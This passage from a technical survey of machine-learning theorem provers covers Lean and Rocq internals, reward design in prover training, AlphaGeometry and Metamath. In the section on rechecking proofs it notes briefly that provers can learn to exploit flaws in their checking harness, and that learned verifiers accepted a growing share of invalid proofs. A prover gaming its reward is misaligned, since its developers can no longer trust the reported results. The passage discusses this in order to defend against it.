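Without the Guide, more than 80 percent of the generated problems eventually had conclusions of the form "*A* or *B*", often with many parts. Such problems can be difficult without teaching the solver anything useful. With the Guide, the share stayed close to its level in the original problems. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had solved more of the problems than a related 671-billion-parameter model could solve with four attempts at each.

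The results show that some control over quality helps, but that control might not have to come from human taste. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, propose a mathematical measure of how diverse a set of theorems is. *CompassPlay* (2026) tests a reward based on how training would change the solver's parameters. The conjecturer does well if training on its new problem would change them in the same direction as training on a known proof of a related theorem, whether or not a mathematician would like the problem.

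### How hardware affects what a prover learns

SGS also gives no reward for any proof that uses `try`, an ordinary Lean command that runs a tactic and carries on if the tactic fails. Bailey and colleagues banned it because the solver often used it in ways that got Lean stuck in infinite loops. A prover trained in SGS therefore learns to avoid a valid command for practical rather than logical reasons.

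Lean was taking twice as long to check STP's proofs as the model took to write them, so Dong and Ma gave less weight to slow proofs. They multiplied the weight of a proof that takes *T* seconds to check by β^*T*, where β is less than 1. If β were 0.95, a proof that took 2 seconds would have a weight of 0.90, and one that took 20 seconds would have a weight of 0.36. This preference for proofs that Lean could check quickly came from the balance between their processors for running the model and those for running Lean, and they might not have needed it with more processors for Lean.

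A time limit has a similar effect but is less gradual. In the EPFL training setup, 870 of 24,576 proof attempts reached the 60-second limit. Milikic and colleagues checked these again with a limit of 600 seconds and got an answer for 797. Of those, 463 (58.1 percent) were valid proofs that had received no reward in training. Timeouts affected only 3.5 percent of all attempts, but slow proofs probably aren't a random sample, so the limit discourages some methods more than others.

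Adding processors doesn't always help. Going from 32 to 64 Lean processes made checking 15 percent faster, but going to 96 added less than 1 percent. The harness has to wait for the slowest proofs in each batch, however many it checks at once.

### A network that predicts what Lean will do

To avoid this wait, Milikic and colleagues trained neural networks to predict Lean's response. They trained one of them, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 4.84 million Lean programs. It reads a proof and writes a copy with the goal states and any error message filled in.

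They compared its predictions with Lean's real output on 2,004 programs. A block is one inserted goal state or message, sometimes both together, and it counts as correct only if it matches Lean's text exactly, apart from spacing. The score, called block F1, is:

```
F1 = 2 × matching blocks / (predicted blocks + real blocks)
```

If Lean produces four blocks and the network predicts six, of which three match, the score is (2 × 3)/(4 + 6), or 0.6. The network averaged 0.969 on valid programs and 0.623 on invalid ones.

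Some of these predictions are easy, such as the first goal state, which mostly repeats the theorem. Later ones depend on how tactics such as `simp` rewrite a goal and how Lean prints the result. A network can evidently learn much of this behaviour from examples alone, including many of the conventions people built into it. It does less well on invalid programs. It predicted no error for 260 of the 1,002, and it sometimes identified the right mistake but worded the message differently. Milikic and colleagues suggest that errors are harder to predict because they are rarer and more varied.

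They then used the predictions in training. A second network rejects proofs that look wrong, and the 4-billion-parameter network then checks the rest. Together, the two networks classified 87.8 percent of test proofs correctly. During training, Lean and the networks check the same 1,024 proofs in parallel. When the networks finish, after about 90 seconds, the harness uses Lean's result for the roughly 43 percent of proofs that have one and the networks' prediction for the others.

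Three copies of the same prover trained with different sources of reward, and Lean checked their final proofs on all 488 miniF2F problems:

| Source of reward | pass@1 | pass@32 | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 53.8% | 72.8% | – |
| Lean with a 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 seconds |
| Lean and the networks | 62.2% | 72.4% | 720 seconds |
| Lean with a 13-second limit | 59.8% | 69.7% | 720 seconds |

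The hybrid method cut the time per step by 31 percent with almost no change in pass@1. Shortening Lean's limit to 13 seconds saved as much time but produced a weaker prover. This is unusually direct evidence that a harness affects what a prover learns, because the starting model, the problems and the version of Lean were the same. Only the hybrid training was repeated, with similar results, so the exact size of the other differences is uncertain. The scores also don't show whether the prover with the shorter limit learned to favour faster tactics or just learned from fewer correct proofs.

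Predicted rewards can go to invalid proofs. As training went on, the share of invalid proofs that the two networks accepted rose from 17.8 to 28.9 percent. Lean still supplied many of the rewards, which probably limited the effect of these errors.

### Checking proofs again

Harnesses that rely on Lean itself have also accepted invalid proofs, and provers can learn to exploit such flaws. A good safeguard is to recheck each accepted proof with software that doesn't depend on the harness.

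Kripner and Straka export every proof that NanoProof finds as an ordinary Lean file and run Lean on it directly. AlphaProof's harness tests each tactic as the prover uses it, and Lean's kernel then checks the complete proof term. Milikic and colleagues use Lean alone for their final scores, so a mistaken prediction can affect what the prover learns but can't count as a solved problem.

A second check should start from the original theorem statement instead of the prover's copy, and should list the axioms the proof depends on. For extra protection, it can use a second kernel such as Lean4Lean.

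It's safer to check each proof before using it for training than to wait until the end. A check at the end corrects the reported score, but by then the prover may have received thousands of rewards for bad proofs. Checking earlier adds little work on hard problems because so few attempts succeed. In Dong and Ma's experiment, it would have meant rechecking 131 proofs of the unproved statements, after 2.5 million first checks.

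## Source code, machine words and text encodings inside the formal system

A prover can learn very little about its computer from a time limit. Other facts about computers are part of the formal system itself, so a prover can state and prove them. In Lean, for example, this is a theorem:

```
example : System.Platform.numBits = 32 ∨ System.Platform.numBits = 64 :=
  System.Platform.numBits_eq
```

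`numBits` is the word size, the number of bits that a processor normally handles at once. The theorem has a proof because Lean's developers declared the constant with a guarantee that its value is 32 or 64, a restriction that doesn't follow from logic alone.

### Machine integers in Lean

Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, but Lean also has integers of fixed size. The Lean Language Reference's *Fixed-Precision Integers* lists widths of 8, 16, 32 and 64 bits, plus the word size, each with a signed and an unsigned version. An unsigned 8-bit integer can be anything from 0 to 255, and counting past 255 starts again at 0:

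```
example : (256 : UInt8) = 0 := by rfl
example : (0xff : Int8) = -1 := by rfl
```

`0xff` is 255, or eight bits that are all 1, which is −1 in the usual convention for signed integers. Lean defines these fixed-width types in terms of ordinary lists of bits, so the theorems about them are mathematics about remainders. People chose which widths to include, and a 7-bit type would have been equally easy to define.

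Word-sized integers are more awkward. Keremidchiev (*Problem with USize*, 2024) asked why `rfl` could prove that 1 × 1 = 1 for natural numbers but not for word-sized integers. Lean computes the product by taking the remainder after dividing by 2^32 or 2^64, but the kernel has no access to the actual word size. A proof must therefore cover both cases or use a rule that works for every width, such as *x* × 1 = *x*.

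Another user, Henrik Böving, replied that moving a proof to a different computer shouldn't change whether it is valid. There could also be a contradiction if a 32-bit computer could prove that the word size is 32 and a 64-bit computer could prove that it is 64, and anyone who combined files from both could then prove anything.

Unlike a proof, a running program can reveal the machine's actual word size, which the command `#eval System.Platform.numBits` prints. The Lean Language Reference's *System and Platform Information* lists similar constants that show whether the computer runs Windows or macOS. The tactic `native_decide` can turn a program's result into a proof, but it adds an axiom for that result, which a harness that checks axioms can detect and reject.

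### Unicode's missing characters

Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's writing systems. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Characters*, a character in Lean is a 32-bit integer together with a proof that Unicode allows it. LeanSearch's *Init.Data.Char.Basic*, a copy of the source code with added explanations, shows the condition that the number *n* must meet:

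```
n < 0xd800 ∨ (0xdfff < n ∧ n < 0x110000)
```

In decimal, the valid numbers run from 0 to 55,295 and from 57,344 to 1,114,111. GNU's documentation for another programming language calls the 2,048 missing numbers "an artifact of the UTF-16 encoding".

Unicode originally had room for 65,536 characters, one for each 16-bit number. When this turned out to be too few, its designers reserved 2,048 of the numbers for use in pairs, with 1,024 choices for the first half and 1,024 for the second. The pairs allow for another 1,048,576 characters. Adding the original 65,536 numbers gives 1,114,112, the upper limit in Lean's condition. Both the gap and the limit therefore come from UTF-16, the encoding that uses these pairs, although Lean stores its strings in UTF-8.

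The source file also favours English. Its test for letters accepts only A to Z and a to z, so "é" fails. The default element of the character type is "A".

### Floating-point numbers

Floating-point numbers approximate real numbers using a fixed number of bits. The most common format, binary64, has one bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the digits. It is part of IEEE 754, the standard that modern processors follow.

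Lean's kernel used to be unable to compute with these numbers. It couldn't even prove that 0.0 = 0.0 + 0.0, an example in the Lean Language Reference's *Floating-Point Numbers*. In August 2026, Lean's developers gave them a definition in the logic, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) includes this new theorem:

```
example : 0.1 + 0.2 != 0.3 := rfl
```

Binary64 can't represent 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 exactly, just as a finite decimal can't represent 1/3. The computed sum of 0.1 and 0.2 is about 0.30000000000000004, while the closest available number to 0.3 is slightly too small. The theorem would be false for real numbers.

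The developers tested their definition against results from real processors. Some operations remain outside the logic. Lean's *Init.Data.Float.Float* notes, for instance, that compiled programs get sines and cosines from C functions, which the kernel can't evaluate.

Rocq relies on the computer more directly. According to its manual, Rocq has built-in integers, binary64 numbers, arrays and byte strings, and treats their basic operations as axioms. Even a proof that 1 − 1 = 0 for these integers depends on four assumptions, including that the built-in equality test is correct. For fast floating-point calculations, Rocq uses the processor's operations and assumes that they follow IEEE 754, so a faulty processor could make it accept a false theorem.

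### Why Rocq's integers have 63 bits

Rocq's built-in integers have 63 bits. A prover can discover this without reading the manual by adding 1 to 2^63 − 1, which gives 0. The usual widths are 8, 16, 32 and 64 bits, and Rocq's differs for a reason unrelated to logic.

Rocq's developers wrote Rocq mainly in a language called OCaml. A word in OCaml's memory can contain either an integer or a pointer, which is the address of some other data. OCaml has to tell them apart so that it can find and reuse memory that a program no longer needs. The addresses are always even, so their last bit is 0. OCaml therefore sets the last bit of every integer to 1:

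```
the number 5 in binary:   101
what OCaml stores:        1011
```

On a 64-bit computer, this leaves 63 bits for the number. Rocq's *Library Coq.extraction.ExtrOCamlInt63*, which translates these integers into OCaml, describes them as "native 63-bit machine integers". On a 32-bit computer, an ordinary OCaml integer has only 31 bits, so the translation uses OCaml's separate 64-bit type for numbers written out in a program.

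Someone who knew only the formal system could work out part of this explanation. The precision and range of Rocq's floating-point numbers fit a 64-bit format exactly, which suggests that the machine is 64-bit and that Rocq's 63-bit integers are one bit short. The missing bit isn't a sign bit, because the signed version of the integer type also has 63 bits, so something other than arithmetic must be using it. That use can't be learned from the theorems, and guessing it would take some knowledge of how programming languages manage memory.

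Lean uses a similar trick. On a 64-bit computer, it can always store a 32-bit integer directly, but it sometimes has to store a 64-bit integer elsewhere in memory and keep a pointer to it. The Lean Language Reference explains that a value stored directly must fit in one bit less than a pointer. But Lean's 64-bit type has all 64 bits in the logic, so the reserved bit affects speed and memory use but doesn't appear in any theorem about the type.

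### Why developers include these types

One reason is speed. Lean defines *a* + *b* by adding 1 to *a*, *b* times, so 7 + 1,000,000 would take a million steps. According to a source code comment that LeanSearch reproduces, the kernel and the compiler use a fast arithmetic library instead. Rocq's built-in integers similarly make it practical to check proofs that involve a lot of calculation.

Another reason is that people want to prove things about real programs. Suppose a program searches a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the remaining part. It finds the middle by adding the first and last positions and dividing by 2:

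```
first = 200, last = 250

ordinary integers:   450 / 2 = 225
8-bit integers:      194 / 2 = 97
```

With 8-bit integers, the sum wraps around from 450 to 194, so the program looks outside the part of the list it is supposed to search. A proof about ordinary integers would not reveal this mistake. The same thing can happen with 32-bit integers if the list is long enough.

Companies have paid for this kind of checking since the 1990s. In 1994, users learned that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong because its designers had left entries out of a table. For example, it calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Replacing the processors cost Intel hundreds of millions of dollars.

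The following year, J Strother Moore and Matt Kaufmann worked with Tom Lynch of AMD to prove in ACL2 that the division program for AMD's K5 processor rounded its results correctly. David Russinoff later used ACL2 on the floating-point circuits of AMD's Athlon processor and found errors that testing had missed. At Intel, John Harrison used his own proof assistant, HOL Light, to verify algorithms for division, square roots and functions such as sine. All of them needed a formal account of how processors round numbers before they could state their theorems.

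De Moura (2026), in *The State of Lean*, lists Amazon's cloud business, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as industrial users of Lean. He also reports that `bv_decide`, the tactic for problems about bits, solves 96 percent of a standard set of such problems, compared with 99 percent for the best specialised solver. The Lean Language Reference demonstrates the tactic on a fast way to count the 1s in a 32-bit number, taken from *Hacker's Delight*, a book of programming tricks. A group that wanted a proof assistant only for pure mathematics would have had much less reason to build any of this.

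### What Lean's source code contains

In 2025, Lean's developers replaced the old compiler, written in C++, with one written in Lean. According to de Moura, only the kernel and the runtime (the software that supports compiled programs as they run) are still in C or C++. The kernel has about 8,000 lines. Everything else is Lean code, with English names and comments.

Some comments describe problems that only a person choosing names would have. For example, the comment beside Lean's `AndOp` operation explains that the name `And` was already in use for the logical "and". The source also contains the wording of error messages next to the code that decides when to show them, so a model trained on it may have learned what a message means before making the mistake that triggers it.

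A prover doesn't need to have trained on the source to reach some of this text. A Lean program can inspect its environment, which is the collection of definitions and theorems currently loaded. This one looks up the comment attached to `AndOp`:

```
import Lean
open Lean

#eval show CoreM (Option String) from do
  findDocString? (← getEnv) ``AndOp
```

The prover sees the comment only if its harness passes on the output.

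### Four degrees of exposure

Provers therefore differ greatly in how much of this material they can reach:

| What the prover can use | How it could learn about computers | Systems with this kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas only | A formula happens to involve machine words or characters | Laurent and Platzer's network for loop invariants; DeepHOL comes close |
| Printed goals | Names and notation also provide hints | AlphaProof, NanoProof |
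| Programs that it writes | It can run commands and, if the harness allows it, read comments and files | Coding agents such as Codex |
| Source code in its training data | It has already read about them before it tries to prove anything | Milikic and colleagues' networks; probably most large general models |

A system can belong in more than one row. AlphaProof exchanges only tactics and printed goals with Lean, but its network first trained on a large amount of code and mathematical text. Provers that write whole Lean files could include programs in them unless the harness blocks it, though they usually learn only from whether Lean accepts the file.

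Milikic and colleagues describe their networks' training data unusually clearly. Before learning to predict Lean's output, the networks trained on about 130 million tokens of Lean source code and documentation. Developers could train a prover in the same way. Companies that build large general models rarely list their training files, but those models were probably trained on at least some of Lean's implementation. Its source is public, and Qwen tends to write obsolete Lean 3 syntax, which shows that it learned from old Lean code.

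Restricting what a prover can run therefore doesn't remove what it learned in training. To limit a prover to formulas, its developers would have to control its training data as well as its harness. They would also have to check what Lean loads by default, because its basic files include machine integers and characters. A prover that works only on algebra might never be given a goal that mentions them, but it could still find them if it could search the environment.

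### What Metamath leaves out

A proof checker can do without nearly all of this. People have independently written Metamath verifiers in C, Python, Java, Haskell and Rust, among other languages, and the Python program mentioned earlier has only about 300 lines. A verifier mainly has to substitute and compare sequences of symbols. It doesn't need built-in machine integers or floating-point numbers, and the language it's written in has no effect on which theorems are true. By contrast, Rocq's integers would probably not be 63 bits wide if its developers had chosen a language that didn't reserve a bit.

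Leaving these types out makes some work much harder. Metamath would be a poor tool for checking a processor because its proofs are already long. Anyone who tried would first have to define machine words and rounding, and those definitions would bring the human choices back as part of the library.

Metamath files contain one trace of computing history. They can use only ASCII characters, a set from the 1960s that covers the English alphabet, digits and common punctuation. But a verifier only has to tell one symbol from another. A researcher could replace every symbol and theorem name with a number and delete the English comments, and a verifier adapted to the new format would accept the same proofs.

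## AlphaGeometry's deduction engine and the geometry written into it

Nearly all of Metamath's mathematics is in its library, whereas the developers of AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind released in January 2024, built theorems of plane geometry into the software itself. AlphaGeometry's deduction engine derives every fact it can from a problem's assumptions, and when it gets stuck, a language model suggests new points to add to the diagram. Trinh, Wu and colleagues trained the language model entirely on theorems and proofs that the engine had produced (*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, 2024).

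AlphaGeometry used a specialised geometry language because stating olympiad geometry in Lean would have taken a lot of groundwork. Hubert and colleagues later had the same problem with AlphaProof. Mathlib's geometry library lacked material on incircles and congruence, for example, so they gave the pure geometry problem at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) to AlphaGeometry's successor.

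### Writing down a problem

An altitude of a triangle is a line through one corner at right angles to the opposite side. Suppose the altitudes from *B* and *C* cross at *H*. Then the line *AH* is perpendicular to *BC*, so all three altitudes pass through *H*. In AlphaGeometry's language, the theorem looks roughly like this:

```
a b c = triangle a b c;
h = on_tline h b a c, on_tline h c a b
? perp a h b c
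```

The second line puts `h` on the line through `b` perpendicular to `ac` and on the line through `c` perpendicular to `ab`. The question mark introduces the goal. Each new point can have at most two conditions relating it to earlier points, so the software can draw the diagram one point at a time, and the assumptions can't contradict each other.

The engine then reasons with a small set of predicates, which are the kinds of statement it can make. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, list nine for the original system:

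- Two segments have the same length.
- Two lines are parallel, or perpendicular.
- Three points lie on a line, or four on a circle.
- Two angles are equal, or two ratios of lengths are.
- An angle has a given size, or a ratio has a given value.

The engine has no predicate for a point lying between two others or inside a triangle. It also measures angles between whole lines, so it treats 40° and −140° as the same. This removes many of the separate cases that people have to consider when a diagram can be drawn in different ways, but it makes some problems impossible to state properly.

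### A short angle chase

The engine's rules have the form "if these statements hold, then so does this one". Two of them are about circles:

- If *P* and *Q* see the segment *XY* at the same angle, then *P*, *Q*, *X* and *Y* lie on a circle.
- If *P*, *Q*, *X* and *Y* lie on a circle, then *P* and *Q* see *XY* at the same angle.

The engine applies every rule to every combination of points that fits, adds the conclusions to its list of facts, and repeats until no new facts follow. The resulting list is called the deduction closure. Unlike most Lean tactics, the engine works forward from the assumptions.

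Trinh and colleagues use the altitude theorem to show how extra points can help. Let *D* be the point where *CH* meets *AB*, and let *E* be the point where *BH* meets *AC*. A proof can then go like this:

1. *D* and *E* both see *AH* at a right angle, so *A*, *D*, *E* and *H* lie on a circle.
2. *D* and *E* both see *BC* at a right angle, so *B*, *C*, *D* and *E* lie on another circle.
3. On the first circle, *A* and *D* see *HE* at the same angle.
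4. On the second circle, *B* and *D* see *CE* at the same angle.

The rest is algebra. Let *s*(*XY*) be the direction of the line *XY*, measured as an angle from the horizontal. Since *E* is on *AC* and *H* is on *CD*, the last two steps give these equations:

```
from step 3:    s(AC) − s(AH) = s(DE) − s(CD)
from step 4:    s(BE) − s(BC) = s(DE) − s(CD)
so:             s(AC) − s(AH) = s(BE) − s(BC)
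rearranged:     s(AH) − s(BC) = s(AC) − s(BE) = 90°
```

The final 90° comes from the altitude *BE*, which is perpendicular to *AC*. *AH* is therefore perpendicular to *BC*.

### Algebra over angles, ratios and distances

People call this kind of calculation angle chasing. Earlier engines of this type could do it only through a few fixed rules, so Trinh and colleagues added a part that handles linear equations in general. It puts the coefficients of each equation in a row of a table and adds and subtracts rows to remove variables, a method called Gaussian elimination. In one of their examples, the engine starts with three equations:

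```
a − b = b − c
d − c = a − d
b − c = c − e
```

The first gives *a* + *c* = 2*b*, and the second gives *a* + *c* = 2*d*, so the engine deduces *b* = *d*.

Taking logarithms turns equations between ratios into linear ones. The equation *AB*/*CD* = *EF*/*GH* becomes log *AB* − log *CD* = log *EF* − log *GH*, which fits in the same kind of table. The engine alternates between rules and algebra, passing new facts between them, until neither produces anything more. This usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

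### Where the rules came from

Trinh and colleagues gave AlphaGeometry its rules, taking the method from a "deductive database" that Shang-Ching Chou, Xiao-Shan Gao and Jing-Zhong Zhang published in 2000, and from JGEX, a later program for drawing diagrams and proving theorems about them. The rules are themselves theorems, such as that the line joining the midpoints of two sides of a triangle is parallel to the third side, or that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. Proving either from the axioms of geometry would take several steps, but the engine applies each in one step, much as a Lean prover can cover several steps by calling a powerful tactic.

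Descriptions of AlphaGeometry give different numbers of rules. Trinh and colleagues mention 75, but they are describing the work of Chou and his colleagues. LMCRC, the Huawei research centre behind a revised version called Newclid, numbers AlphaGeometry's original rules from r00 to r42, which makes 43. AlphaGeometry needs fewer rules partly because it stores equal objects together, so it doesn't need a rule that *a* = *b* and *b* = *c* give *a* = *c*. The algebra also makes some rules unnecessary, such as the rule that two lines perpendicular to a third are parallel, which Newclid 3.0 leaves out.

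The software contains more geometry than these 43 rules. In *Newclid*, Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024) found further rules hidden in the program's 16,000 lines of code, such as one connecting perpendicular lines with an angle of 90°. The engine used these rules in proofs without naming them.

Mistakes in this code can matter more than mistakes in a Lean tactic, because AlphaGeometry has no small kernel that rechecks a finished proof. LMCRC reports that an incorrectly defined function in the algebra produced a faulty proof. Sicca and colleagues found a subtler flaw in AlphaGeometry's published solution to a 2009 IMO problem. The solution defines a new point as an intersection of two circles, but two circles can meet at two points, and the software picked one at random without recording which. Some steps of the proof are false for the other point.

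### How the engine produces training data

To train the language model, Trinh and colleagues needed many examples of useful extra points. They produced them in this way:

1. A program draws a random diagram using constructions such as midpoints, circles and perpendicular lines.
2. The engine derives everything it can about the diagram.
3. For each derived fact, the software traces the proof back to the assumptions it used. Where the proof uses algebra, an optimisation program looks for the smallest set of equations that gives the result.
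4. The software tries leaving out extra points and runs the engine again to see whether the proof still works.
5. Points that the proof needs but the statement doesn't become the answer that the language model has to learn.

For example, stating the altitude theorem, that *AH* is perpendicular to *BC*, requires constructing only *A*, *B*, *C* and *H*. If the random diagram also contained *D* and *E*, and the proof used them, the software's last step is to move their construction from the problem into the solution. The model then trains on the problem without *D* and *E* and learns to add them.

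Running this on 100,000 processors for 72 hours produced about 500 million examples, of which 100 million were unique. About 9 million included extra points. The language model had only 151 million parameters. It trained first on all the proofs, then on those with extra points. To solve a problem, the model suggests a construction and the engine recomputes the closure. They repeat this until they find a proof or reach a limit.

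Tracing back a proof can also show that a problem includes an unnecessary assumption. AlphaGeometry solved a 2004 IMO problem without using the assumption that a certain point was a midpoint, so its proof covers a more general theorem.

### What the training data inherit

The training data contains only proofs that the engine could find, so the language model learns which points help this engine. These may differ from the points that would help a person. For example, an olympiad contestant may add a point because it makes a good centre for an inversion, a technique that turns some circles into lines. The engine has no rule for inversion and can't complete such a proof, so the training data won't show the point as useful unless it also helps in some other way.

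The results fit this account. Without the initial training on all the engine's proofs, AlphaGeometry solved 21 of 30 test problems instead of 25. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that learning what the engine can deduce helps the model choose points. But the model without that stage also had much less training overall, which may explain part of the difference. AlphaGeometry2 provides better evidence. Chervonyi and colleagues link its failure on two IMO problems, from 2018 and 2023, to techniques missing from the engine, including inversion and projective geometry. A proof without those techniques might exist, but it would be longer and need more extra points.

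People also supplied the constructions used in the random diagrams. These include named points such as a triangle's centroid, where the lines from each corner to the midpoint of the opposite side meet. Trinh and colleagues attribute the system's rediscovery of well-known theorems to these constructions. A sampler limited to lines and circles could still produce a centroid, but far less often, because it would need to take several particular steps in a row.

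"Without human demonstrations" is accurate in a narrow sense. The language model began with random weights, and its training data contained no problems or proofs written by people. Google DeepMind (2024) makes the same claim in its announcement. But people still gave the system a lot of geometry, in the form of 43 theorems, a list of useful constructions and a method for chasing angles.

Trinh and colleagues write that the two parts of the engine "do not require any design choices in their implementation", because the closure depends only on a problem's assumptions. This holds only once somebody has chosen the rules, which is a large design decision. The program was also not fully deterministic. Sicca and colleagues found that the random coordinates of a diagram could change the proof, because hidden checks compared whether the corners of two triangles ran clockwise or counterclockwise.

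However, the human preference for symmetry in geometry problems did not shape the data. Most of the random theorems lack such symmetry, since nobody chose them for their appearance.

### What each part contributed

The test set contained 30 problems adapted from IMO competitions since 2000. It left out geometric inequalities and other problems that the language couldn't express. Trinh and colleagues compared several versions of the system:

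| What the system used | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Rules | 7 |
| Rules and human construction heuristics | 9 |
| Rules and algebra | 14 |
| Rules, algebra and extra points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Rules, algebra and human construction heuristics | 18 |
| Rules, algebra and the trained language model | 25 |

The heuristics are 18 instructions from Chou and his colleagues for adding points. One applies when *OA* and *OB* are equal and perpendicular, and extends *AO* beyond *O* by its own length. The rules alone solved seven problems, and the rules with algebra solved 14. Adding the heuristics solved four more, while adding the trained language model instead solved 11 more. More than half of AlphaGeometry's 25 solutions therefore needed no language model.

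In the comparison, the heuristics ran on 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half. AlphaGeometry used four graphics processors per problem and a shared pool of 10,000 ordinary processors for the engine. It still solved 21 problems when it kept 8 possible lines of construction at a time instead of 512.

On a larger set of 231 problems, which included textbook exercises and famous theorems, the heuristics solved 213 (92.2 percent) and AlphaGeometry solved 228 (98.7 percent). Sicca and colleagues take the small difference as evidence that the engine accounts for most of AlphaGeometry's success. It does on ordinary problems, but the language model matters most on the problems that the engine and the heuristics fail to solve. AlphaGeometry left 3 problems unsolved, compared with 18 for the heuristics.

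### Wu's method and a proof with coordinates

A system can also prove geometry theorems with hardly any geometric rules. In the 1970s, Wu Wenjun developed a method that gives each point coordinates, turns the assumptions into polynomial equations, and checks by algebra whether the conclusion follows. The altitude theorem is easy to prove in this style. Let *B* = (0, 0), *C* = (*c*, 0), *A* = (*u*, *v*) and *H* = (*x*, *y*):

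```
BH is perpendicular to AC:    x(c − u) − yv = 0
CH is perpendicular to AB:    (x − c)u + yv = 0
adding the two:               c(x − u) = 0
```

Since *B* and *C* are different points, *c* isn't 0, so *x* = *u*. This means *H* is directly above or below *A*, so *AH* is perpendicular to *BC*. This proof needs no circles or extra points. Wu's full method systematically eliminates variables in this way, but on harder problems the polynomials can become enormous.

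Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems, each within 48 hours. Sicca and colleagues cite a later study in which it solved 15. Chervonyi and colleagues collected results in which Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21 without a language model, and Wu's method and the full AlphaGeometry system together solved 27.

Wu's method carries much less human geometry than AlphaGeometry's engine, although someone still has to choose which statements to translate into equations and how. Trinh and colleagues chose a rule-based engine instead, partly because the proofs from Wu's method aren't readable and partly because they considered step-by-step search more human-like and more likely to work in other areas of mathematics.

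### The missing Pythagorean theorem

The original AlphaGeometry couldn't use the Pythagorean theorem. Sicca and colleagues find it inconceivable that a human contestant could solve the IMO problems it solved without knowing that theorem, and they argue that AlphaGeometry "overfits" on olympiad geometry compared with plane geometry in general. It also couldn't answer school questions such as finding the third angle of a triangle from the other two. Its algebra could calculate the angle, but the language had no working way to ask for it.

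The Pythagorean theorem doesn't fit the engine's algebra because *a*² + *b*² = *c*² isn't linear in the lengths. Taking logarithms turns products into sums but doesn't make a sum of squares linear. Olympiad problems rarely give lengths as numbers, so a benchmark made of them does little to reveal this limitation.

Newclid added predicates for numerical lengths and a rule that calculates the third side of a right-angled triangle from the other two. This lets Newclid use the Pythagorean theorem inside other proofs, but it doesn't let the engine do general algebra with squared terms.

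Adding more theorems didn't always help. Sicca and colleagues first tried well-known theorems such as Pappus's theorem and Simson's line theorem. These shortened some proofs but didn't help the engine solve any more of the 30 problems. The researchers then tested the engine on very simple questions and found that it lacked basic facts about circles. For example, it couldn't derive that a fourth point on a circle is as far from the centre as the first three. With such facts added, Newclid proved a 2008 IMO problem that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve. A person had to supply four extra points, but the original engine failed even with them.

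Two other failures came from the predicates. One 2008 problem asks about the point where two particular tangents to a pair of circles meet. The circles have four common tangents, which cross at six points, and only one of these points has the property in the problem. The predicates can't distinguish them, so any proof the engine produced would also apply to the five points where the claim is false. A 2021 problem is true only when a certain point is inside the triangle, a condition the engine's predicates can't express. More training for the language model could not fix this, because the engine would need new predicates and new rules about position.

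### AlphaGeometry2

AlphaGeometry2 adds predicates for linear equations with several angles or lengths, for problems that require finding a value, and for points that move along a line or circle. Its language can express 88 percent of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66 percent for AlphaGeometry's. The problems it can't express include those with inequalities, non-linear equations or an arbitrary number of points. The new predicates address part of Newclid's criticism, but AlphaGeometry2 still has no general way to state facts like the Pythagorean theorem.

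The new engine also allows two names for the same point. Suppose lines *a* and *b* cross at *X*, and the goal is to show that *X* lies on a circle. It may be easier to start from a point *X*′ where *a* meets the circle and show that *X*′ lies on *b*. Two different lines cross only once, so *X*′ must be *X*. The original engine couldn't make this argument because it didn't accept two names for the same point.

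Otherwise, Chervonyi and colleagues made the engine much faster while keeping its logical strength about the same. On 25 problems that the engine can't solve alone, its average running time fell from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4 seconds. They also trained larger language models on about 300 million theorems and ran several kinds of search at once that shared the facts they proved. The models ran on Google's TPUv4 AI chips.

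| System | The 30 problems | All IMO geometry, as 50 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original engine alone | 14 | 14 |
| New engine alone | 15 | 16 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 27 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 30 | 42 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 | 40.9 |

The new engine alone solved only two more of the 50 problems than the old one, while the whole system solved 15 more. The new rules and predicates therefore explain little of the improvement unless they also made the language model's suggestions more useful, as the rule about identical points probably did. A faster engine can also test many more suggestions in the same time.

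Chervonyi and colleagues also trained models on ordinary language instead of the special geometry language, with similar results. The notation seems to matter much less here than which facts the engine can derive from the problem.

### Later engines, and heuristics again

Other groups have since beaten the original AlphaGeometry's score, one of them without a language model. GenesisGeo, from September 2025, uses a faster version of Newclid's engine and a 0.6-billion-parameter language model. It solved 24 of the 30 problems with one model and 26 with two. InternGeometry, from December 2025, is an agent based on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. It proposes extra points and intermediate claims, and can exchange messages with its engine more than 200 times per problem. It solved 44 of the 50 problems after training on only 13,000 examples.

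HAGeo, also from December 2025, replaces the language model with construction heuristics and runs entirely on ordinary processors. It solved 28 of the 30 problems, three more than the original AlphaGeometry. Even adding points at random reportedly reached the level of a silver medallist. Learned suggestions are therefore less essential than they seemed in 2024, when the older heuristics had solved only 18 problems with the original engine. HAGeo and AlphaGeometry choose extra points differently, but both use human-written geometric rules to turn those points into a proof.

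## Provers trained in minimal systems such as Metamath

Metamath's only built-in rule is substitution, which replaces the variables in a theorem with other expressions. Everything else, including logic, arithmetic and geometry, comes from files of axioms, definitions and proofs. The largest of these, set.mm, builds mathematics on set theory and contains about 30,000 theorems written by people.

Researchers have used Metamath and other minimal systems to find out how much a prover can learn when people give it no tactics, no proofs, or even no theorems.

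### One rule and one condition

A Metamath theorem has an assertion and sometimes hypotheses. For example, the theorem `eqtr4i` has the hypotheses *A* = *B* and *C* = *B* and asserts that *A* = *C*. Lample and colleagues show how it can start a proof of 2 + 2 = 4:

```
A  becomes  2 + 2
B  becomes  2 + (1 + 1)
C  becomes  4

left to prove:   2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1)
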